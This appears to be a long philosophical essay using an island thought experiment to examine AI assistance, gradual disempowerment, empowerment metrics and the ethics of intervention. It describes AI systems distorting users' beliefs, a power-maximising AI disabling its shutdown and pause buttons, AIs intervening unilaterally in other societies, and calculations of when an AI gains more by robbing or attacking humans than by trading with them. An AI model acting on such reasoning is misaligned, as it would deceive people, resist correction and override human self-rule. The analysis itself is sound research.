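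Rawls's target seems too low for the island, though. The islanders have an elected council that nobody has accused of wrongdoing. If that is enough to make their institutions decent, the outsiders have no duty of assistance and could keep the medicine to themselves. We can keep the idea of a target but set it higher. The AI might help until the islanders can make the medicine in their own factories and train their own staff to give it.

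Even help with a target can be very intrusive. *Rawls' Duty of Assistance* points out that a duty to help societies become well-ordered is a duty to change, or vigorously shape, their political and social institutions. An AI that refused to leave until it was satisfied with the council could end up designing it, which would be hard to distinguish from paternalism. Rawls tried to prevent this by forbidding paternalism and by making the final aim of assistance the freedom and equality of the people being helped.

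Pogge (2004), in *“Assisting” the global poor*, considers it a serious error that people in rich countries tend to start by asking how much of their wealth to give away. In Drew's summary, Pogge's main complaint is that global economic institutions play a major role in keeping poor countries poor. If the outsiders' AI had ruined the island's fishing industry by underselling it, the islanders would have a claim to fairer terms of trade, and calling those terms assistance would be misleading.

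### How welcome help can end self-rule

Kulveit et al. (2025), in *Position*, describe a process that they call gradual disempowerment. Economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they couldn't work without them. If AI takes over people's roles in these systems bit by bit, people lose their means of keeping the systems on their side, and no AI ever has to seize power. On the island, it might go like this:

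1. The AI does more and more of the island's work better and more cheaply than islanders can, so employers and the council choose it.
2. Most of the island's income now comes from machines, and the council lives on taxes on the machines instead of taxes on wages.
3. The council no longer needs people's work. Schools and clinics used to pay for themselves by producing healthy, skilled taxpayers, and now they are only an expense.
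4. Then the council stops needing people's consent. A strike stops nothing. AI systems do the jobs of the clerks and police officers who might once have refused an order.
5. Elections continue, but AI systems write the news and draft the policies. If the council ignored a result, the voters would have nothing to bargain with.

Steps 2 to 4 resemble a common explanation of why governments that rely on oil revenue often neglect their citizens. Kulveit et al. add that the changes can reinforce one another, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy. They think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

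*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the argument, calls the argument's claim about culture a great point. Until now, a culture's customs had to keep people productive enough to survive. A fashion that left everyone too exhausted to work would have ruined the society that adopted it. When machines do the work, the same fashion does the economy no harm, so nothing forces the culture to abandon it.

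The best objection is that people could lose their jobs without losing control. Retired people have no jobs, but they still own shares and vote. The islanders could own the machines, tax them and share out the income. If each islander also had an AI adviser aligned with them personally, it would warn them at step 2 about step 4. The people who hold power would have strong reason to keep it. On this view, the real danger is that a few people end up with all the power, which could happen even if humans in general stayed in control of the machines.

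Good advisers would help a lot, and they make the process look much less inevitable. But a hospital manager who knows where the trend leads will still lose patients by refusing to use the AI, so the islanders would have to act together. Their shares would also have value only while the courts enforced property rights, and those courts would belong to a government that needed nothing from shareholders. Even the danger described in the objection is bad enough for the islanders. If thirty councillors controlled all the machines and needed nobody's cooperation, self-rule would be over even though humans were still in charge.

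The process also has to continue long enough to finish. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of this kind assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. But islanders who lost their jobs might elect a council that banned AI from the hospitals. They would be most likely to succeed at step 1 or 2, while the island still needed them.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

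In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar on a much smaller scale, in how individuals use an AI assistant. Two of the four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. They expect that before AI systems replace people, teams of people and AI assistants will outcompete people working alone. If the assistants distort what their users believe and do, even work that people still appear to direct could drift away from human values.

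The study covered 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. The study defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

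The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, from none to severe. For example, Claude might distort a user's beliefs by agreeing that there is a government plot. A user might also ask Claude to decide whether they are a good person, or send their partner only messages written by Claude, unchanged. The approximate rates in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

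| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

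In about one conversation in 2,100, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In about one in 5,600, the user seemed to have acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, but people who regret taking advice don't always come back to say so.

The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't their own. But it stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because they didn't know the beliefs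 were false.

This makes people's approval an unreliable measure of how well an AI is helping them. The islanders might rate the AI highly throughout the five steps above. The usual training methods may not correct the problem. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training, on 360 prompts they had designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies. Picking the answers that the model scored highest did not much change how often such replies occurred.

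In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell why. The kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed. Claude's severity ratings are also rather rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

For the islanders, the study's definition of disempowerment is a bigger limitation. Sharma and colleagues count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so they don't count someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but now has GPS. By this standard, a doctor who could no longer treat anyone without the AI might be fully empowered as long as the AI cooperated. The study did record dependence separately, and found severe cases in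 about one conversation in 2,500, including users who said they couldn't get through the day without Claude. Potential for disempowerment was more common in conversations like these.

### Counting the outcomes people can bring about

Another approach ignores people's values and measures how much they can do. In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and later states of the world:

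Empowerment = max I(A ; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, S′ is the later state, and the maximum is over all probability distributions over the agent's actions. Critch's measure of how much gets through a boundary also uses mutual information, but here a high score means the agent has many actions that reliably lead to different results.

If every action has a guaranteed result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An islander who can reach four states has log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and one who can reach eight has 3 bits. Someone in a locked cell who ends up in the same state whatever they do has log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Unreliable actions give less empowerment. A light switch that always works gives its user 1 bit, but one that has the opposite effect 10% of the time gives only about 0.53 bits.

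An AI could use this measure to help people without guessing what they want, since more empowerment is useful for almost any goal. Problems arise when there is more than one person. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed three simulated agents on small grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each tried to reach goals, while an assistant learned to help only the user. The researchers then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level when the assistant acted at random. They calculated empowerment three steps ahead, using a version of the measure based on the agents' actual behaviour instead of the maximum.

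The experiment used 100 generated layouts for each type of assistant. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and when it worked out the user's goal and pursued that.

| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Pursuing the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
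| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants stayed on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing it did not help the user. Assistants that pursued the user's goal and could freeze the bystander froze it almost every time it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that maximised empowerment had learned to expect random movement from the bystander, so they had less reason to stop it.

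None of these assistants was hostile to the bystander. The outsiders' AI could harm the islanders in the same way by buying up every ship in the region to give the outsiders more choice of transport. If the AI worked for the island's majority instead, the 200,000 who want to leave could be the bystanders it harms.

The obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which Yang and colleagues tried on 110 layouts. In 106 of these, an assistant that considered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The assistant that considered both increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached noticeably fewer goals. The layouts are tiny worlds in which neither person adapts to the assistant, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often real assistants would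 have these effects. But the results do show that an AI can reduce a third party's options simply by helping its user well.

### Power for everyone

Measuring people's power as a simple sum lets an AI offset one person's loss with a large enough gain to someone else. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a way of combining people's power that makes this harder.

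The measure of a person's power starts with a list of goals that the person might have. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability that the person would achieve it, given what they know, how well they reason and how other people behave. It squares each probability and adds the results to get X. The person's power is log₂ X, so someone who is certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power.

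Squaring the probabilities favours reliable options. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has X = 2, or 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has X = 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits.

The AI combines different people's power by adding up 1/X for everybody, and it tries to keep the sum low. Suppose two islanders each have two certain options, so the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the AI leaves one islander with only one option, their term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however many options the other islander gets. Heitzig and Potham chose the formula partly because it stops the AI from trading away a person's last binary choice for any gain to one other person.

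However, gains to many other people can outweigh that choice. Suppose each of the 200,000 islanders who want to leave has two options, staying or going, and each of the other 9.8 million has eight. Closing the border would add 200,000 × ½ = 100,000 to the sum. If it also gave everyone else a ninth option, that would subtract 9.8 million × (1/8 − 1/9), or about 136,000, so the AI would favour closing the border. Heitzig and Potham's formula has a setting for stronger aversion to inequality, which raises X to a higher power. Using the sixth power would protect the 200,000 against any gain to the majority, but a lone islander could still lose their last choice.

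The AI is also supposed to maximise human power only softly. It usually picks the action with the best score but sometimes picks others, in case the formula has missed something important and maximising it fully would be disastrous. With the setting in Heitzig and Potham's experiment, an AI choosing between two actions would take the better one about 97% of the time if the other scored twice as badly.

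In that experiment, a simulated robot shared a small grid with one person. A locked door blocked the person's way, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then move out of the way. The last step is encouraging because the robot helped without taking control, but its task was much simpler than looking after an island.

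Heitzig and Potham also worked out how such an AI would behave in other simple situations, and some of the results are worrying. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate. It might gain more power than the people it was helping, for instance by making discoveries that only it could use. It would usually disable a button that would destroy it, and if it thought it was very useful to people, it might disable its pause button too.

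It also wouldn't automatically avoid making people dependent. To prevent this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against people. In an invented example, islanders who rely on AI-run hospitals have eight options each while the AI works and one if it fails. Islanders who keep their own doctors have six while it works and four if it fails. The AI divides 1 by the number of options, averages over the chance of failure, and prefers the lower score. If it assumed it would never fail, it would prefer dependence, because 1/8 is less than 1/6. If it had to assume a 10% chance of failure, dependence would score 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.21 and keeping the doctors would score 0.9 × 1/6 + 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.175, so it would train the doctors. It would do the same at any assumed chance of failure above about 5%.

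### What the measures miss

All these measures count options without accounting for their value. An islander who can choose among eight brands of soap scores 3 bits, the same as one who can choose among eight careers. Somebody has to decide which differences between outcomes count as different goals, and that decision could matter more than anything in the formula.

They also miss manipulation that doesn't change people's options. If the AI persuaded every islander that fishing was shameful, they could still go fishing, and their empowerment would stay the same. The usage study is better at detecting this because it assesses whether people's judgements are their own, but it only assesses each conversation separately.

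The measures are even less informative about self-government. An AI that obeyed every islander's personal requests could give each of them enormous power over their own life while leaving the council with no real decisions to make. The AI could also take the islanders' power back. Counting bits for the council as well as individuals might help, but then the AI would have to weigh the council's power against that of the 200,000 people the council won't let go.

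The council could check for dependence more directly. For one month a year, it could run a district's hospitals without the AI, which would stand by for emergencies. If the staff managed, the islanders would know that they could still end the arrangement. If they didn't, the council would learn which skills to rebuild while the AI was still willing to teach them.

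## When intervention is justified

An island's ability to manage without the AI includes the ability to do harm. Suppose the council, which is holding the 200,000 people who want to leave, starts killing them. The outsiders' AI could end the killing within minutes, and hardly anyone would say it should stand by out of respect for the island's self-determination. Most injustices are less extreme, and philosophers have long disagreed about how severe an injustice must be before a foreign power may step in.

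### Freedom from outside

In "A Few Words on Non-Intervention" (1859), reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*, Mill asked whether a free country may help another people to overthrow its own rulers. He thought this was seldom right, for the following reasons:

1. A people stays free only if it values freedom enough to defend it against anyone at home who tries to take it away.
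2. The only good evidence that people value freedom this much is that enough of them will face hardship and danger to win it.
3. The struggle also teaches them to value it, because people become attached to things they have made sacrifices for.
4. If foreigners win their freedom for them, they have neither passed the test nor learned the lesson. Some general or group of conspirators will soon end their free institutions, or keep them only for show.

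Mill made an exception for tyrannies that rely on foreign arms. When the Hungarians rose against Austria and were close to winning, Russia sent troops to help crush them. Mill thought it would have been honourable for England to oppose those troops, since doing so would have restored a balance that Russia had upset.

History doesn't always support step 4. The Allies imposed democracy on West Germany and Japan after 1945 and it lasted, although both countries had some earlier experience of elected parliaments. Step 2 may also fail in future, because it assumes that a determined people can beat its rulers. Soldiers and police officers come from ordinary families, so a ruler whom everybody hates will eventually have nobody left who will obey. If AI systems did the council's policing, the islanders could love freedom as much as anyone in history and still lose. But if those systems came from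 abroad, Mill's exception would apply, since he counted any government kept in power by foreign support as a foreign one.

Mill also thought that protectors are responsible for what their protection makes possible. British troops guarded Indian princes against both invasion and rebellion, which removed the main restraints on the worst of them. He therefore held Britain accountable for half a century of misrule in Oudh, and considered its annexation by Dalhousie's government long overdue. But many people in Oudh apparently did not see the annexation as a rescue, since the region became a centre of the great rebellion the next year, in 1857.

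An AI that guarded the island's council against everyone would be responsible in the same way for what the council did to the 200,000. It could put this right without annexing the island, by continuing to stop invaders but refusing to protect the council from its own people.

### Does a government fit its people?

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer built on Mill's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and defended his position against four critics in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980). In his view, foreigners must presume a "fit" between a government and its people, meaning that the people are governed according to their own traditions. Foreigners know too little about a country's history and loyalties to judge otherwise. The citizens may still be entitled to rebel, but this doesn't give anyone else a right to invade.

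Walzer lets outsiders set the presumption aside in a few cases. They may help a nation in active revolt against an empire or a multinational state, and they may counter another power that has already intervened in a civil war. They may also stop a government from massacring, enslaving or expelling very large numbers of its people.

The philosopher David Luban objected that this protects governments at their subjects' expense. He thought that a state has rights against outsiders only if its people consent to it, and that a war can be just if it defends rights nobody can do without. These include safety from killing and torture, and enough food, clean water and shelter.

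Walzer answered that a right to shape one's own institutions is worth little if foreigners can overrule the result. In Nicaragua, the Sandinista rebels lost their first campaign against the Somoza dictatorship in 1978 and won the second in 1979. In between, they had to negotiate with other groups and make promises about how they would govern. Luban thought a foreign army should have rescued them in 1978, but that would have cut this bargaining short and given foreigners a part in choosing the new regime.

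Walzer then imagined an intervention without violence. An imaginary Algeria is ruled by a repressive religious dictatorship whose rule has deep roots in the country's culture. Sweden has a chemical that it could put in the water supply to turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat, with no sense of loss. The new Algerians would respect civil liberties and treat women as equals. Walzer was certain that the Swedes should not use the chemical, because the Algerians value their religion and politics, and outsiders may not override those values.

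Luban replied in *The Romance of the Nation State* that Walzer's standard for intervention was too strict. Mueller (2006), in *Michael Walzer on the Moral Legitimacy of States*, quotes Luban's description of what Walzer called "ordinary" oppression. Every year a mid-sized dictatorship might execute dozens of people, torture hundreds and jail thousands for their politics, while millions more watch what they say. Luban asked why the jails are so full if the government and the people are united. He also saw no reason for outsiders to presume their own ignorance, since they can consult scholars, expatriates and spies.

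The claim of ignorance would be even less convincing from an AI that had read everything written about the island. Mueller points out that Walzer could drop this claim and rely on the respect that foreigners owe to a community's internal life. The Swedish example already relies on that respect instead, because nobody in it is unsure of the facts.

The chemical in Walzer's example would stop the repression, but it would also erase the political and religious beliefs of a whole people. Suppose the Swedes could instead make the locks fail in every room where the police torture prisoners. The Algerians would keep their religion, their traditions and even their dictator. Someone horrified by the chemical could easily approve of this, so the example is a much better argument against erasing people's beliefs than against rescuing them from torture.

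### The threshold for force

Governments tried to settle the matter after the massacres of the 1990s. In *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, a body set up by Canada, proposed that a state's right to be left alone gives way when it can't or won't protect its people from serious harm. Military force requires large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, either under way or about to happen. It must also pass four further tests:

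- Right intention: the main purpose is to stop people from suffering.
- Last resort: there are reasonable grounds to believe that milder measures would fail.
- Proportional means: the operation is no larger, longer or more intense than it has to be.
- Reasonable prospects: it will probably work, and is unlikely to do more harm than inaction.

The commission wanted the UN Security Council to authorise any such operation. World leaders adopted a version of the idea at a summit in 2005. According to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*, they said they were ready to act together against genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. They would act through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their populations. The two paragraphs they agreed on leave out most of the commission's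 tests, although the condition about peaceful means is close to its test of last resort.

If the council began killing the 200,000, it would clearly cross both thresholds. Refusing to let them leave would probably cross neither, so the outsiders would have to rely on measures like diplomacy, trade restrictions and offers of a new home.

### If nobody gets hurt

An AI that could intervene without bloodshed would pass some of these tests much more easily. Suppose Luban's dictatorship executes 60 people a year and an invasion would kill 20,000. It would take more than 300 years for the invasion to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If the AI could remove the dictator without hurting anyone, it would save more lives than it took as soon as it prevented one execution.

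The AI could reliably stop the executions, but Mill worried about what happens afterwards. People who took no part in their own liberation would have had even less practice in defending their freedom than people rescued by an army. If the AI stayed to defend it for them, they would be free only as long as the AI wished.

The last-resort test is harder for a powerful AI to pass than for an army. An army has few options between threatening and invading, while the AI could expose the torturers by name, offer every prisoner's family a home abroad, or jam the secret police's radios. The more of these it can do, the less often it can claim that only a takeover would work. We also can't infer its principals' intentions from its power, and that power doesn't give it the Security Council's authority.

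If loss of life were the only reason for a high threshold, the threshold should fall almost to zero when an AI could intervene with few deaths. The AI would then have grounds to overthrow nearly every government on Earth, since nearly all of them wrongly imprison or kill somebody.

One reason to keep the threshold for intervention high is that an AI that could intervene easily would do so often, and would make frequent mistakes. Suppose the AI reviews 1,000 alleged emergencies a year, of which 50 are real, and it misjudges 2% of the real ones and 2% of the false ones. It would intervene rightly in 49 cases and wrongly in 19, so 28% of its interventions would be errors even though it judged 98% of cases correctly. Governments make mistakes too, but the prospect of casualties makes them hesitate to intervene.

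Another reason is that people lose their say over their own affairs in a bloodless takeover just as they do in a bloody one, and perhaps more completely, because they get no chance to resist. Walzer based the ban on invasion partly on the expectation that citizens would fight back, and thought an invasion nobody resisted was a lesser crime or no crime. That reasoning can't apply to an AI that acts before anyone can object, because people's failure to resist wouldn't show consent.

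So the ease of intervening is a good reason to lower the threshold for small acts, but not for large ones. The AI could break the locks on the torture rooms even if the oppression would never justify a war, because this takes nothing from the Algerians that they have a right to keep. Walzer might allow this, since his argument was about military force and outsiders deciding a country's constitution, and he left room for other kinds of pressure. Breaking the locks might bring down a dictatorship that depends on torture, and so affect who rules. But no government has a right to stay in power by torturing people, and Algerians would still choose the next one.

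### Children inside a closed group

The victims might belong to a small community within the island. Feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" (1997) that special rights for cultural groups often strengthen the men who run those groups. Much of the harm to women and girls happens at home, where outsiders don't see it. Okin wanted any negotiation over group rights to include younger women in particular, because older women often help enforce the rules.

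Chandran Kukathas defended almost the opposite view, most fully in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He compared a free society to a group of islands, each with its own way of life. People may leave their island, but no central authority may reform it. Kukathas accepted that this meant tolerating groups that kept their children from school or denied them conventional medicine, because he was more afraid of a state with enough power to stop them.

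That fear has some basis, since for much of the twentieth century Australian officials took Indigenous children from their families, often claiming to act for the children's welfare. But the freedom to leave does little to protect a six-year-old, or a girl whose family marries her off before she has learned to read.

Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds, sometimes even for a child who will die without one. In many countries a judge can overrule that one decision and authorise the transfusion without taking charge of the child's upbringing. The child then goes home with the same parents, and the congregation carries on as before.

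The AI could treat a village on the island similarly. If the villagers refused the life-extending medicine for their children, the AI should ask whether the children could take it later. If the medicine worked as well at 18 as at 8, the children could decide for themselves when they grew up. If the village mutilated its daughters, they could no longer make that choice for themselves as adults, so the AI would have a strong case for stopping the practice.

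Adult women are a harder case. Walzer says that foreigners may not treat a local feminist movement as speaking for the whole people until it has itself won enough support to change the country's politics. Okin's work suggests why that support may never become visible, since women whose families control their money and schooling can hardly organise. The AI could offer a safe house to any woman who asked, without deciding for the village how it should live.

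### Suffering on a private computer

Carlsmith thinks liberal societies will face a new version of this problem once people can create suffering minds on their own computers. He argues that you may not abuse digital minds in your own backyard, just as you may not abuse children there.

An AI would often be unsure whether there was a victim. Suppose an islander torments a million copies of a program, and there is a 1% chance that such programs can suffer. The expected number of victims is 10,000, although the actual number is either a million or zero. An expected number that high would justify raiding almost any data centre.

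The AI could deal with much of this uncertainty by choosing a reversible act, such as pausing the program and saving its exact state. The pause would end any suffering, and if the program can't suffer, its owner would lose a little time. Deleting the program would be worse in both cases, because it would either end a million minds or destroy someone's property. During the pause, the island's courts could examine the evidence. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty placed the first responsibility for protecting people on their own state, and the same order makes sense here. If the courts refused to protect any digital mind, however good the evidence, the AI would have a much better case for keeping the program paused.

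Deciding how the AI should find such programs is harder. To catch every one, it would have to watch every computer on the island, including those that hold private letters and plans for the next election. That would give it enormous power over people who had done nothing wrong. It could instead search only where it had specific evidence, just as police need evidence to get a warrant to search a house. Some suffering would then go undetected, possibly a great deal if digital minds are easy to create.

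### A neighbour with a dangerous weapon

Suppose the islanders are a few months from building an engineered virus that could kill everyone on Earth. The responsibility to protect was not meant for this case, because the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty kept the protection of people inside another state separate from self-defence, for which international law already allows force. Mill also exempted legitimate self-defence from his rule, and Mueller notes that Walzer permits some pre-emptive strikes.

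It would be dangerous for the AI to consider only expected deaths. A 0.125% chance of killing eight billion people comes to ten million expected deaths, which is the island's whole population, so a suspicion of that size would be enough to justify killing everyone on the island. The AI should have good evidence that the weapon is real and nearly ready before it intervenes, and should then do the least that removes the danger. If there was only one laboratory, destroying it would be enough.

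In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many that are beneficial and some that are mixed, but might one day draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if people had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. With billions of people able to make them, someone would have. He suggests that the world might survive such a discovery only with very effective preventive policing and global governance. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones.

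If every kitchen on the island could produce the virus, the AI would have no single laboratory to destroy. The smallest effective measure might be to monitor everyone permanently, which would be hard to tell apart from ruling them. The AI could still watch only for the ingredients of the virus and leave all other decisions to the council. It could also look for a vaccine or a filter that made the virus harmless, and stop monitoring if it found one.

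Mill wrote that a civilised government with "barbarous" neighbours can't always limit itself to defence, and ends up either conquering them or breaking their spirit until they depend on it. He regarded this as the history of British India, and did not think the conquered had a right to object. His argument is also a warning, because an AI could reason the same way about any neighbour that might someday build something dangerous.

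The islanders could make the same argument against the outsiders, whose AI may look to them like the most dangerous weapon in the world. If a credible threat to everyone justifies interference, the islanders would have been entitled to stop the outsiders from building it. They may also want the virus only as a deterrent. This doesn't give them a right to threaten eight billion people, but it does mean that the outsiders should accept the same inspections they impose.

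### The kinder species

Yudkowsky explored this kind of symmetry in a short novel, *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). A human starship meets the Babyeaters, an intelligent and honourable species that eats most of its own children. The children are conscious and suffer terribly, but the Babyeaters regard the practice as the essence of goodness. Peter Watts remarks in *In Praise of Baby-Eating* that the crew find it surprisingly hard to explain why the practice is wrong. While they are considering how to end it, a much more powerful species, the Superhappies, arrives. The Superhappies have abolished pain among themselves, and they are as appalled that humans let their children suffer as the humans are by the Babyeaters. They intend to remove humanity's capacity for pain, change the Babyeaters too, and adopt some of both species' values in return.

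The humans' own reasons now work against them:

1. The Babyeaters allow terrible suffering, and the humans are strong enough to end it.
2. The Babyeaters' sincere belief that the practice is good doesn't make it good.
3. So the humans may remake the Babyeaters.
4. The humans also allow suffering that a stronger species could end, and they too sincerely believe that their way of life is good.
5. So the Superhappies may remake the humans.

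In one ending, humanity gives in. In the other, the crew destroy a human colony's star to close the route to Earth, killing billions of people.

Severity alone doesn't separate the cases, because some human children die in agony. Being eaten alive is far worse than anything in an ordinary human childhood, and a threshold of severe harm would exclude grazed knees and broken hearts, but it wouldn't exclude those deaths.

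It matters more that the Babyeaters inflict the suffering on their children, whereas nobody inflicts cancer on a human child. Carlsmith observes that when we think it right to cross a boundary, we often do so to stop someone from violating another boundary inside it, as in child abuse or genocide. That gives the humans a reason to act against the Babyeaters, while the Superhappies could deal with cancer by offering a cure. If human parents refused the cure for a dying child, the Superhappies would be in the same position as the judge who orders a transfusion, and could treat the child without changing anyone's nature.

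The remedies differ too, because rescuing the children would stop one practice, while removing pain from every human would alter how people think, love and remember. Step 3 is therefore a mistake even before the Superhappies arrive. The children's suffering gives the humans a right to save them, but not to remake their parents. Carlsmith notes that the humans in the story look for ways to save the babies while preserving Babyeater culture.

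According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions to the story is to prefer the ending in which humanity accepts the change. The Superhappies could offer the change to those readers, but the readers' enthusiasm wouldn't entitle anyone to change the rest of us.

A principle that fits these cases is that a stronger power may step in when someone is inflicting, or is about to inflict, severe harm on others who haven't agreed to it, and may then do only what is needed to stop it. Human farms and slaughterhouses inflict severe harm on tens of billions of animals a year, so a kinder species could use the principle to justify closing them. People who would rescue the alien children but want their own farms left alone need to point to some further difference between the victims, such as intelligence, and the Superhappies might not accept that this difference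 matters.

The principle isn't neutral either. The Babyeaters would reject it, just as some slaveholders thought that abolition violated their way of life. Carlsmith accepts that liberal tolerance takes a stand of its own. But the strong can apply the principle without assuming that their own values should prevail everywhere, and they could still accept it if somebody stronger turned up.

### Stopping a wrong and leaving

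Rescue is hardest to tell apart from takeover when the wrong is central to a society. To save the Babyeaters' children, the humans would have to police every family and find homes for most of the next generation. Abolishing slavery likewise transformed the American South. But the slaves were Southerners too, and abolition gave them some control over a society that others had run at their expense. A large change can be part of a rescue if the power it removes goes to the victims and their neighbours instead of the rescuer.

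According to a 2021 summary, Luban's "Just War and Human Rights" distinguishes a nation from the state that rules it, so outsiders could be justified in acting against an illegitimate government but not in annexing its people. The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty also defined the aim of an intervention as protecting a population, "not defeat of a state".

Walzer cites India's intervention in what is now Bangladesh as a justified rescue, because Pakistan's army had murdered tens of thousands of people and millions had fled. The war ended in December 1971, and Indian troops left the new country within months. Vietnam invaded Cambodia seven years later and ended the Khmer Rouge's mass killings, but its army stayed for a decade and kept a government of its own choosing in power. An earlier withdrawal might have let the Khmer Rouge return, so we can't say that a rescuer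 must always leave by a fixed date.

On the island, the AI could disable the council's weapons and carry the 200,000 to safety while leaving the courts, schools and taxes alone. If the councillors tried again, it might have to detain them and let the islanders elect replacements, with the 200,000 voting too. It might need to keep some guards in place after the election. But the AI would have an interest in finding that the danger continued, so a body that neither it nor the outsiders control should decide when to remove the guards, and the survivors should have a say in that decision.

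## Reasons of self-interest and reciprocity for holding back

An AI that had rescued the 200,000 islanders might be impossible to remove. If it cared about their right to govern themselves, it would still have a reason to leave. But the outsiders might have built an AI that gives no weight to the islanders' autonomy, perhaps because they don't value it themselves. Such an AI could still hold back if absorbing the island would do its principals more harm than good.

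### Trading with people who are worse at everything

An AI that does every job better than the islanders may still gain by hiring them, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Comparative advantage depends on what each party gives up by doing a job, not on who does it best.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers but has to keep its computers in repair. Suppose that in an hour it can find 1,000 primes or repair ten racks of computers, while an islander can find one prime or repair one rack. The AI then gives up 100 primes for each rack it repairs, while the islander gives up only one. If the AI provides medical research in exchange for each repair, and that research takes as much computing as finding 20 primes, it comes out 80 primes ahead per rack. The better the AI gets at finding primes, the more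 of them it gives up by stopping to repair a rack, so the trade can remain worthwhile however capable the AI becomes.

This shows that trading is better for the AI than leaving the islanders alone, but not that it is better than robbing them. According to *Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, robbery seems to be better for the AI when the property, minus the resources used to steal it, is worth more than anything its owners would produce with it. Suppose the electricity that supports an islander for an hour would let the AI find another 150 primes. The islander's repair gains the AI only 80, so the AI does better to take the electricity and fix its own racks.

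Salib and Goldstein accept this. In their view, the trade lasts only while the AI is short of something that people don't need. An AI short of advanced chips could pay people in electricity, but one short of electricity would have reason to "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a very capable AI might build fusion plants and end its own shortage. That would help the islanders only if it happened before the AI took their power stations. Horses could still pull carts after tractors arrived, but their feed cost more than their work was worth. The number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960.

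Salib and Goldstein want the law to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue because they think this would make humans safer, whatever the moral standing of AIs. Humans and AIs would then both lose a great deal of future trade by fighting. In their model, a side that attacks while the other cooperates gets 5,000, and each round of trade gives each side 3, so trade has earned more than an attack after 1,667 rounds.

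They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But more rounds aren't always enough. If the AI values each round 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of rounds is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better however long the trade could have lasted. If a round lasts a day, this AI is rather impatient, since it values a gain a year away about 31% less than the same gain now. If a round lasts a year, it attacks even though it is more patient than almost any human investor.

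War destroys resources, which gives both sides another reason for peace. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both should prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. But suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1%. The AI can then expect about 98% and the islanders about 1%, which leaves 1% to bargain over. If the AI can take the island without a fight, nothing is left to bargain over.

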